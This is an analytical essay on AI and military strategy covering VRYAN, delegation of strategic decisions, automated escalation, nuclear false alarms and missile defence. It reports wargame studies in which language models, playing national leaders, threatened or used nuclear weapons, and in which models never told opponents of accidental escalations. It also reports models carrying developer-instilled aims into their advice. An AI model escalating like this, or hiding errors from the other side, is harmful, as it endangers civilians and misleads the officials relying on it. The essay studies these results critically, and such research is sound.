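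The KGB's wider search for signs of war had a similar flaw. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that his colleagues sent Moscow alarming reports they didn't believe, because Moscow had asked for them. One suggested sign of war was a rise in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors are unpaid. Such reports made the original fear look better founded than it was.

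Salisbury doubts that VRYAN brought the world close to nuclear war, and Soviet leaders had feared a surprise attack long before they had the program. But they had years to question its assumptions, so time alone does not make strategic automation safe. A modern language model is less rigid than VRYAN and can criticise the question it receives. Yet if an official asks only how soon the enemy will attack, the model may still answer as though an attack is coming. It would be better to also ask what evidence would show that the enemy is not planning one.

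### Being good at strategy and having the right to decide

Suppose a reliable adviser tells a government that it has a 70 per cent chance of retaking a lost province within six months, and that about 20,000 people would die in the attempt. A better strategist might find a plan with an 80 per cent chance, or one with 12,000 deaths. Skill at planning doesn't determine whether the province is worth that many deaths. In a democracy, the people who make that choice have to defend it to the public and can lose office over it.

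M.L.R. Smith, a professor of strategic theory in Canberra, draws a related distinction between intelligence and judgement in *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026). Like Goldfarb and Lindsay, he expects judgement to become more important as machines make analysis plentiful, but he doesn't assume it will remain exclusively human. Another article in the magazine questions whether machines can match biological intelligence at all. Smith sets that dispute aside because he is concerned with what the systems can do.

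A model can also have aims of its own. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often recognised that its opponent was exploiting its restraint, but it didn't change course and lost. Payne suspects that training rewarded the model for avoiding conflict, though he can't prove this from outside the company. Many people would welcome that preference, but a government using such a model could get advice shaped by aims its developer instilled, perhaps unintentionally.

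A 2026 War on the Rocks article about AI agents in combat points out that a person who accepts a military post becomes answerable for what happens there, while an AI agent does not. It concludes that commanders must take responsibility for every authority they give such agents and every risk that comes with it.

Authority also has a practical use, because a strategy works only if people follow it. *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) models an organisation in which each decision earns points if it is right for its own circumstances, and two decisions earn extra points if they fit together. In a simplified example, these are worth 3 and 5 points. An army's best separate choice is an offensive, and the foreign ministry's is a peace offer. Each earns 3 points, but they clash, so the total is 6. If the army pauses to support the peace offer, it loses its 3 points, but the two decisions now fit together,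 and the extra 5 points bring the total to 8.

The foreign ministry will rely on the pause only if it expects the army to keep to it. A strategist can create that expectation by being convincing or by having formal control. Gans assumes that AI will be most competent and most convincing where data are plentiful, so it would need the least formal power there. It would need the most for decisions that depend on judgement, where people have the least reason to trust it. Gans presents this as a thought experiment, and the conclusion depends on his assumption about where AI does well.

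*Can AI Do Strategy?* predicts that organisations will hand strategic work to AI where they can measure its performance, even if other tasks need deeper reasoning. Its example is trading in financial markets, where competition moved decisions to machines once firms could verify that they did better. The essay gives four conditions for such delegation, and two wartime decisions meet them very differently:

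| Condition | Ordering ammunition | Accepting a ceasefire |
|---|---|---|
| People can score decisions often | Yes, against monthly use | No, the results may take years |
| They can limit or reverse mistakes | Usually | Often not |
| They can say what a good result is | Yes | They may disagree sharply |
| They can hold someone responsible | Yes, through ordinary audits | Only the leaders who agree to it |

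This is a more useful guide than a rule that keeps machines out of strategy. It would also let AI take on forecasting before it helped set war aims. The danger is that leaders will come to prefer aims they can measure, as American officials did when they counted enemy dead in Vietnam.

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, thinks that competition will make most of these distinctions irrelevant. In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), he predicts that AI will run the decisive opening battles of future wars and that any country keeping people in or on the loop will lose. He would still leave the decision to start a war to people. Before the fighting, staff officers and AI would write down the commander's intent, probably in tens of thousands of pages, and AI agents would follow it for the rest of the war.

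Lacey's argument for removing people is mainly about speed, and it is most persuasive for the first hours, when millions of drones and software agents might be fighting at once. But he also expects that the losing side may refuse to accept defeat, and that the war would then return to soldiers fighting on the ground. Leaders would then have time to reconsider their aims, so it is hard to see why they should not be able to give new orders.

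His own example shows how much that order would have to settle. If losses in the Taiwan Strait became very heavy, he writes, AI agents might shift forces there from other regions or abandon operations in the strait. Either move could be an efficient use of drones in a machine's calculations, but it could also decide whether Taiwan remains self-governing. Someone would have to state before the war how many losses Taiwan was worth, the kind of judgement Payne thought people often reach only as events unfold.

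## Does automation make escalation more likely?

Automation can make escalation more likely, mainly by leaving people less time to stop it. It can also reduce the risk, because governments tend to retaliate less for a lost machine than for lost lives. Most of the evidence comes from wargames and surveys rather than real crises. In the best-known recent study, language models playing the leaders of nuclear powers threatened or used nuclear weapons in every game. Later work suggests that the game's rules may explain part of that result.

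### Less time to reconsider

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. It usually happens in turns: one side acts, the other interprets the action, and its leaders then decide whether to respond. Interpreting the action takes the most thought, and it is the easiest step to skip when weapons and software speed up the others.

In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without permission from Moscow. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) recounts that President Kennedy then said the United States should bomb the air-defence sites if they fired on more planes, and that his brother Robert reportedly made a veiled threat of such strikes in the negotiations that ended the crisis. An automated system programmed to destroy any site that fired on an American aircraft would have struck within minutes, before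 anyone in Washington could ask whether Moscow had meant to attack.

Speed can also narrow commanders' choices. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure a list of responses that leaves out more creative solutions.

Leaders can use the time that software saves to think longer, but only if their opponent isn't using similar software to act faster.

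### Machines reacting to machines

Two automated systems can escalate even if each follows a rule that looks sensible by itself. In an invented example, two hostile navies each use software that keeps one more missile launcher active than it detects on the other side. Then one launcher comes on by mistake. If each response takes five seconds, one side has 20 launchers ready after 95 seconds. If an officer had to approve each response and took ten minutes, reaching 20 launchers would take more than three hours, long enough for someone to telephone the other side. Neither navy could have found the problem by testing only its own software.

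The usual analogy is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026, *Delegating Destruction*). US regulators found that a fund manager's program had begun selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts, which are bets on share prices. The program set its pace by the volume of trading and ignored the price. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped to stop the fall, and most prices recovered that afternoon.

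The crash shows that programs can interact to produce a result that none of their owners wanted, but it is a poorer guide to what would happen in war. An exchange can halt trading for everyone, and exchanges cancelled thousands of the day's most extreme trades, but nobody can pause two hostile armed forces in that way or cancel a missile strike. Firms can also learn from many small failures because their trading programs interact constantly, while rival armed forces keep their software secret and seldom test it against each other.

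Markets are more fragile in one respect, though. The market fell partly because many programs stopped trading, which left too few buyers. A battle usually calms when weapons stop firing. Armed forces can therefore make their systems safer by having them hold fire when something unexpected happens, although this is dangerous if the unexpected event is a real attack.

### Fear of being struck first

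A government may attack because it fears that waiting will be worse. Let *q* be the probability that the other side is about to strike, *L* the harm of being hit first, and *W* the harm of a war that the government starts itself. If waiting does no harm when no attack comes, striking first looks better whenever *q* is greater than *W* ÷ *L*. If *L* is 100 and *W* is 80, leaders would have to be more than 80 per cent sure of an attack. If software became so much better at finding the enemy's hidden missiles that a first strike would destroy most of them, and *W* fell to 40 as a result, leaders would only have to be more than 40 per cent sure.

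The other side can do the same calculation. Its missiles have become easier to find, so it has more reason to expect an attack and to fire early. That raises *q* for the first government, even if neither side wanted a war.

Attacks on ordinary military targets can add to this fear. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, points to satellites that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A country that blinded such a satellite to protect its ships could appear to be preparing a nuclear strike.

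Automation can also make escalation less likely, because a country that is sure it could retaliate has less reason to fire early. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the Soviet Union's Dead Hand, a semi-automatic system that monitored Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

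A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite the destruction of the country that made it. Strategists compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other must swerve to avoid a crash.

Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation can serve the same purpose. A leader may lose the nerve to launch, but a computer doesn't care about the cost unless someone programs it to. They tested the idea with an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version people control the launch, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically. The table shows how the automated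 version changed people's answers:

| People surveyed | Belief that Russia would launch | Support for using force anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 800 UK citizens, 2023 | 12 percentage points higher | Lower |
| About 1,060 UK citizens, 2024 | Higher | No statistically significant change |
| 117 UK members of parliament, 2024 | No change, at about 39% | 9 percentage points lower |

The members of parliament (MPs) became less willing to use force, but they did not become more convinced that Russia would launch. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less certain of their estimates, or may have expected voters to forgive them for backing down from such an unusual threat.

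The second survey used weaker wording than the first, omitting a sentence that said a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, which may explain its weaker result. The MPs saw both versions of the threat, which makes a small sample more informative but also lets participants guess what the researchers are comparing. All participants read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on. In a real crisis Russia would have to prove this, which would be hard if, as Payne has said, outsiders can barely tell whether a weapon is under human control.

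Even an automated threat that works as intended can make nuclear war more likely. Suppose that under an ordinary threat there is a 50 per cent chance that NATO uses force and a 10 per cent chance that Russia then launches, so the overall risk of a launch is 5 per cent. If automation cuts the chance of NATO using force to 41 per cent, a fall like the one among MPs, but raises the chance that Russia then launches to 90 per cent, the overall risk rises to 37 per cent. Accidental launches would add to this risk. In the first survey, the public thought an accidental launch was 13 percentage points more likely with the automated system, although the MPs saw no significant difference.

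### Losing machines instead of people

Drones provide the best evidence that machines can make a crisis less dangerous. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, the United States replied with a cyberattack. President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board.

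These incidents differed in other ways too, so Lin-Greenberg used wargames to isolate the effect of the crew. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams read that the aircraft was a drone, while three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died.

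All three crewed-aircraft teams recommended military strikes, and none of the four drone teams did. If the crew had made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that they would be the three crewed-aircraft teams is 1 in 35. The drone teams still took action. One wanted fighter escorts for future drones and threatened strikes if it happened again. Lin-Greenberg also reports that a survey experiment with military officers supported the result.

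The teams were small and made up of military planners, and elected leaders might worry more than planners do about looking weak. Lin-Greenberg also expects a country to become less restrained if it keeps losing drones.

The wargames measured only the response to a single loss, but governments may also take more risks with drones. Lin-Greenberg makes this point in a later book, according to MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. If drones made each incident a quarter as likely to escalate, three times as many incidents would still lower the total risk by a quarter, but five times as many would raise it by a quarter.

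This restraint also depends on people choosing the response. An automated system would treat a drone as less important than a crew only if its designers had programmed it to.

Faster information can also calm a crisis. Lin-Greenberg cites Mahnken, Sharp and Kim, who argue that drones can reveal an enemy's preparations early enough for the other side to reposition its forces and deter an attack. Live video can also show that the enemy's tanks are still in their sheds, which lowers *q*, the estimated chance of an attack. But the same cameras can locate missiles that would be tempting targets for a first strike.

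### Early wargames with machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes a wargame about a future crisis in the Pacific. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems, much as Schwartz and Horowitz's theory would predict. RAND suggested that crewed forces might deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. This is the drawback of Lin-Greenberg's result, since an enemy who expects little retaliation for destroying a drone has less reason not to attack it. But RAND reported only one game and did not compare it with a version without automation.

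A 2021 study cited by Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, found that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use. Automation may not be the cause, because designers who rely on computers may also write different kinds of scenarios.

Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran the first widely cited study of language models in such games. In each game, copies of a single model ran eight invented countries that interacted over 14 simulated days. Most of the five models tested escalated, some started arms races, and a few games ended in nuclear strikes. The escalation was often sudden and followed no reliable pattern. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

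Lamparth and colleagues (2024) included a human comparison, which most such studies lack. They put 214 national security experts in teams to handle a crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options, and had language models simulate the same teams. People and models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario affected their choices. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, which suggests that the models were poor substitutes for particular kinds of people. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

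### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne's 2026 study used much stronger models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides chose one of 30 actions, which Payne had scored from −95 to 1000:

| Score | Actions |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
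| 0 | Return all forces to where they were before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven non-nuclear steps, from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear warnings, deployments, a demonstration and a threat against enemy forces |
| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes on military targets |
| 850 to 950 | Threats to destroy cities |
| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

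The scores rank the actions, but Payne chose the gaps between them, so an action scored 900 is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one scored 450. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not their scores.

The main results give the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level:

| Model | 450 or above | 850 or above | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
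| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose a concession. The mildest action any of them chose was returning to the starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Nuclear threats seldom worked, and opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions.

The table may slightly overstate actual nuclear use. Payne labels everything from 450 upwards as tactical nuclear use, although 850 and 950 are threats, and on three occasions a side made such a threat when neither side had yet used a nuclear weapon. The table also counts a whole game even if the model chose 450 or above only once. Payne lists 28 choices at 450 or above that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also chosen 450 or above on the last turn of every game, such choices would be only about 11 per cent of the total.

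The rules also rewarded escalation, because the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory and a large enough lead won the game. A person who wanted to win might have refused to make concessions too. Payne did not test human players under the same rules, so his study cannot show whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been.

### Deadlines and accidents

The most striking change was in GPT-5.2, whose highest score in each game had a median of 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. A score of 175 means moving nuclear weapons forward, while 900 lies between the two threats to destroy cities. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one.

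The deadline may not be the cause, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without. The games without deadlines were about alliances and rising powers. The games with deadlines were about scarce minerals, a military standoff, the survival of the regime and an expected nuclear attack. In the last of these, success required "decisive nuclear action", according to the model's briefing. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadlines from the scenarios. He also mentions earlier rounds of the expected-attack scenario in which GPT-5.2 held back when the deadline was not enforced. That supports the deadline explanation, but he gives no figures for those rounds. Running every scenario both with and without a deadline would separate the two effects.

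The deadlines in these games limited the number of turns to between 12 and 20, but did not give the models less time to think. The results show what models may do when they are about to lose and have no later chance to recover. They don't test whether leaders make worse decisions with five minutes to think than with five hours.

In the expected-attack scenario, fear of being struck first depended on the model as well as the briefing. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn, on the grounds that its chance to strike first was disappearing. Claude, given the same kind of warning, opened by returning its forces to their starting positions, because the intelligence was only moderately reliable and acting on it could itself start a war.

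Chance also affected the scores. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. This happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. Only the side whose action was replaced knew that it was an accident. Payne had prompted the models to consider telling their opponent when an escalation was unintended, which can stop a real accident from turning into a war, but no model ever did.

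According to Payne's main text, accidents also caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars. The model chose 725 in one game and 950 in the other, and the accident rule raised both to 1000. But four footnotes state or imply that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war. The main text is more convincing because it gives the original choices, and 725 is three steps below 1000 while 950 is one step below.

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, criticises Payne for counting these accidents in the totals for model behaviour. The criticism is fair, but most of the change in GPT-5.2 remains after removing the two accidents. Its peaks in the eight deadline games were 450, 725, 725, 850, 950, 950, 1000 and 1000. Replacing the two accidental wars with GPT-5.2's own choices lowers the median from 900 to about 790.

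### Do other tests find the same thing?

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found that models recommended using nuclear weapons far less often. They gave eight models written scenarios and asked what a government should do, varying the country and some of the wording. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers, and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

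The studies contradict each other less than they seem to. A model that used nuclear weapons on 2 per cent of its turns would do so at least once in about a quarter of 15-turn games. That is still well below Payne's 64 to 86 per cent, so counting by game explains only part of the difference. Jensen and colleagues also asked single questions, with no opponent escalating in return and no territory to win.

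Both studies tested GPT-5.2. When Jensen and colleagues told the models that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, GPT-5.2's rate of choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use rose by 4.2 percentage points. DeepSeek's rate rose by 8.3 points, but five of the eight models showed no significant change. Telling a model that the situation is desperate can therefore affect its choices, but the effect in Jensen and colleagues' study was much smaller than the change Payne saw.

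The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not see this inconsistency. Some of Payne's 21 games might also have ended differently if he had run them again, so his results should be read with caution.

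*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a small test that suggests escalation may come from the design of the game. AI players led two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute, wrote their own moves and set their own aims. The crisis did not become a war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times and say this is too few to establish the cause. Their game also differed from Payne's in both the players' aims and their freedom to write their own moves, so they can't tell which difference mattered.

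Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that models tend to escalate because of the texts they are trained on. Books on nuclear strategy contain much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and their private doubts rarely appear in the training data.

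Both the training texts and the rules of the game could contribute to escalation, since a model might have learned to escalate mainly when told to win. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing only whether the players choose their own aims and write their own moves. If escalation appeared only when the game supplied the aim, the models' training alone could not explain it. Having experienced officials play some of the same games would also show whether people escalate less.

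### Simulated leaders and real crises

Having a model play a leader in a war game can show how it responds to a situation, which matters if real leaders ask that model for advice. Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). Games between models leave out the official who might reject the advice, so a test of the advisory role would give officials a model's advice in half the games and see whether their decisions changed.

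Such games are much weaker evidence of how human leaders would behave. Panda and Reddie argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, and that a game with only AI players produces data about AI. A model has no family in the target city and no memory of an earlier crisis. No one can check its choices against a real nuclear war between nuclear powers, because there has never been one.

None of these studies traces a real escalation to automation. The best-known automated shootdowns, by Patriot in 2003 and Phalanx in 1996, are a poor test of escalation because they hit friendly aircraft, and the governments involved had no reason to retaliate. The Arms Control Association says that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during its 2025 war with Pakistan, and cites this as an example of how autonomous weapons could provoke nuclear retaliation. Pakistan did not respond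 with nuclear weapons, and the attack alone doesn't show that automation made the war worse.

To trace an escalation to automation, investigators would need to know what the machine did or recommended, what the people in charge believed at the time, and what they would probably have done without the machine. The first two would require military logs and records of private discussions, which governments seldom release soon after a crisis. Automation could therefore have already caused an escalation without outsiders being able to recognise it.

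## What happens when a strategic decision must be made in minutes?

When a strategic decision must be made in minutes, leaders can do little more than accept or reject a machine's warning. The clearest case is a warning of nuclear attack. During false alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983, officers had very little time to think, but they correctly rejected the computer warnings, mostly because other evidence did not support them. A safer approach is to arrange weapons and procedures so that nobody has to decide so quickly.

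### From detection to decision

A Russian land-based missile would take about thirty minutes to reach the United States. In a timeline by Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, a satellite detects the heat of the missile's engines a minute after launch and instantly alerts several command centres. Radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain then track the missile in mid-flight.

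Since 1979 the United States has kept the option of "launch under attack", which means firing its land-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them. According to War on the Rocks, planners allow at least five minutes for the launch itself. That leaves 25 minutes to detect the attack, assess it, reach the president and get a decision.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best. The difference depends largely on how long the earlier steps take. Ten minutes remain if officers need 15 of the 25 to assess the warning and reach the president, but only three remain if they need 22. A missile from a submarine near the coast would leave even less time. Lewis adds that the president cannot recall missiles after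 launching them, even if the alarm turns out to be false.

*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes an "always/never" rule. Crews must always be able to launch when the president orders it, and must never launch by accident or without that order. These requirements conflict when time is short, because a faster procedure makes an ordered launch more certain but leaves less time to find a mistake.

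### Three false alarms

| Date | What the computers reported | What contradicted them |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | An all-out Soviet attack | Satellites and radars showed no launches |
| 3 June 1980 | Two, then 200, missiles from submarines | Satellites and radars showed nothing unusual |
| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles | The satellite's own pictures showed no launch |

In 1979, software simulating a Soviet attack got into the live display at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) points out that the same picture appeared at other headquarters, so it did not look like a local fault. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, the command post without the president. Leaders ruled out retaliation after six minutes, according to the Union of Concerned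 Scientists, which blames a technician for loading a training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) disputes the tape story. It reports that nobody could explain how the simulation reached the live display, and that NORAD's commander later admitted they could not reproduce the failure.

The Pentagon blamed the 1980 alarm on a 46-cent computer chip. NORAD's computer routinely sent messages that gave the number of missiles as 000, and the fault turned some of the zeros into twos. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. The error happened again three days later.

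Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, later described a 3 a.m. call reporting 2,200 missiles. He said he was a minute away from phoning the president when another call cancelled the alarm. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980. Notes by William Odom, the aide who supposedly made the call, have since raised doubts about whether it happened.

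In 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites when the computer reported a launch, then four more. The computer rated the warning's reliability as "highest", but Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. An official commission reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

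The American officers compared the numbers from the faulty equipment with what the satellites and radars were showing. This took no special insight, and a program could have done it if its designers had foreseen the fault. Petrov's reasons would have been harder to program. He knew the satellite system was new and unreliable, and he had been taught that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. He also thought a surprise attack unlikely, even in a tense year.

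Most ambiguous warnings are resolved when more data arrive. In March 1980, American sensors detected two Soviet missiles, one of which could have been heading for Alaska, Canada or the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that officers ended the emergency call after five minutes, when they worked out that both missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

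### How much an alarm proves

Nuclear warning systems, like a ship's defences near busy air routes, face real attacks so rarely that nearly every alarm is false. In an invented example, the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. The system catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over a million days, it would detect nearly all of about ten attacks and give about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real.

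Suppose the same alarm sounds during a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack that day is 1 in 100. The alarm would then mean about a 91 per cent chance of attack. The sensors are the same, so the difference comes from an estimate of what the other government is likely to do. That estimate is a strategic judgement that someone has to make before the alarm sounds.

A second, equally accurate sensor helps a lot if it is independent. On an ordinary day, an alarm from both sensors would raise the chance of attack from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. If the second sensor showed nothing when it should already have detected any missiles, the chance would fall to about 1 in 10,000. But agreement between the sensors adds very little if both send their data through the same faulty computer.

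### Was Petrov's decision judgement or luck?

Petrov told the BBC that he thought the odds were 50–50 and that "they were lucky it was me on shift that night" (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013). He also insisted that he had acted more on gut feeling than logic (WGBH, *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War*, 2017).

Petrov's reasons were better than that suggests. In the invented example, an officer who dismissed an alarm on an ordinary day would be right 99 times out of 100. Petrov also had the kind of experience with the satellite system that Kahneman and Klein think intuition needs. He had seen enough of the system to know that it made mistakes, but nobody had experience of recognising a real nuclear attack.

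One of Petrov's reasons, that ground radar had detected nothing, was weaker than it looks. The radar could detect missiles only once they had risen above the horizon, and missiles fired from the United States would not have done so within the first few minutes, when he had to decide.

The popular story also exaggerates how much depended on him. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that the alarm went up the chain of command automatically. The early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff would each have assessed it. Even if all three had believed it, their most serious step would probably have been a "preliminary command", which connected the launch system but did not order a launch. The Soviet Union planned to wait for nuclear explosions on its own territory before retaliating.

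Other Soviet officers also recognised false warnings. In 1978 a radar commander ran a training program to show the system to a visiting official but did not tell headquarters, and the General Staff received a warning of a Chinese missile attack. The early-warning army cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on alert, and only one obeyed. That order was less alarming than a report of incoming missiles, but the response suggests that other officers besides Petrov were willing to doubt a machine.

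So Petrov's decision was mostly good judgement. It was also lucky that the officer on duty was willing to act on his doubts, and that the faulty system reported five missiles instead of 500. A false picture of an all-out attack, like the one American warning systems showed in 1979, would have removed one of his best reasons for doubt.

### Perimeter

Perimeter, the Soviet system that Schwartz and Horowitz call Dead Hand, automated part of a nuclear launch. Leaders first had to issue a preliminary command. After that, if sensors confirmed nuclear explosions and the leaders could not be reached, a bunker crew could fire command missiles that would broadcast launch orders directly to surviving silos.

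It is unclear how much freedom that crew had. Podvig reports that Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s, but that it lacked support among the leadership and the system never operated that way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation.

Perimeter may have made a mistaken launch less likely by preserving the option to retaliate later, which reduced the pressure to decide quickly. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on command systems, told Thompson (2009) that leaders who received an ambiguous warning could switch it on and wait, instead of launching at once for fear of dying before they could retaliate. Explosions on Soviet soil would also be much easier to confirm than distant launches.

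Bruce Blair, an American former missile officer, worried that the system left launch orders to a few people and relied on so much automation. A crew cut off from Moscow would have had little means of learning that a communications failure or a single accidental explosion had triggered the conditions. Secrecy also limited the system's value as a deterrent, since it could not deter an enemy who did not know about it.

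### Golden Dome

Missile defence in space would leave even less time for a decision than nuclear retaliation does. In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a missile shield, now called Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in orbit. These interceptors would be designed to hit a missile in its boost phase, while its engines are still burning and before it can release warheads and decoys. Global Zero's timeline puts the boost phase of Russian missiles at four to seven minutes, though some solid-fuel missiles burn for only about three.

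Suppose satellites need 45 seconds to detect and track a missile, and the interceptor needs another 100 seconds to reach it. That leaves 95 seconds for a decision if the missile's engines burn for four minutes, but only 35 seconds if they burn for three.

More decision time would require more interceptors. If officers had another 30 seconds to decide, each interceptor would have 70 seconds to fly instead of 100. It could fly only 70 per cent as far and would cover about half the area, so the Pentagon would need roughly twice as many.

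Official and independent cost estimates differ widely. In May 2025 Trump put the cost of the whole shield at about $175 billion. That month the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the space-based interceptors alone could cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years, for a system able to stop one or two missiles from a country such as North Korea. An American Physical Society panel estimated that stopping ten North Korean solid-fuel missiles fired in quick succession would take about 16,000 interceptors.

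Software would have to track each missile and work out which of thousands of orbiting interceptors could reach it. People could then approve the shot in the seconds that remained, or write firing rules in advance as Aegis crews do. Such rules are easier to justify for interception than for retaliation. If letting a nuclear warhead through is 1,000 times worse than destroying a harmless rocket, firing an interceptor makes sense even when the chance of an attack is about 0.1 per cent. Retaliating on such weak evidence would almost certainly start a nuclear war by mistake.

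However, the harmless rocket might be carrying Chinese astronauts or a Russian military satellite. Countries launch more than 200 rockets into orbit every year, and a rising rocket seen from space can look much like a missile. Firing rules would therefore have to account for announced launches, and for the possibility that an announcement never reaches the people who maintain the software. An interception takes seconds and looks tactical, but a mistaken one could create a crisis between nuclear powers.

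### Small acts with large effects

In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson (2022) argues that limiting AI to tactical decisions would do little to contain its strategic effects, because tactical decisions often have strategic results and people who rely on a machine's predictions gradually let it influence their judgement. Johnson expects stress, automation bias and fear of falling behind rivals to weaken any boundary between tactical and strategic decisions. In a shorter version for CSIS, Johnson adds that junior commanders might change an algorithm's settings or ignore its advice in ways that conflict with their government's aims.

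The crew of the USS Vincennes had only minutes to decide and were trying to protect one ship when they shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Yet their decision affected the Iran-Iraq War, which had lasted nearly eight years. Some Iranian leaders took the attack as a sign that the United States was prepared to enter the war on Iraq's side. Iran accepted a ceasefire about two weeks later, though Iraqi victories and economic exhaustion were also important reasons.

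The USS Vincennes's shootdown of an Iranian airliner in 1988 does not show a machine's classification taking the place of human judgement, because Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing and the crew believed each other instead. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are better evidence of this, but the aircraft were allied and their loss did not change the course of the war. Neither case shows the whole process that Johnson describes, though the process remains plausible, since a Patriot crew could make the same mistake with a neutral country's aircraft.

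Johnson concludes that people should stay closely involved at every level of war, but that would help only if they had time and independent information. A rule based on possible consequences could be more practical than one based on the level of war. For example, software might be allowed to fire at small drones on its own but need a senior officer's approval to attack anything that could belong to another nuclear power.

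### More time in 1914 than in 1962

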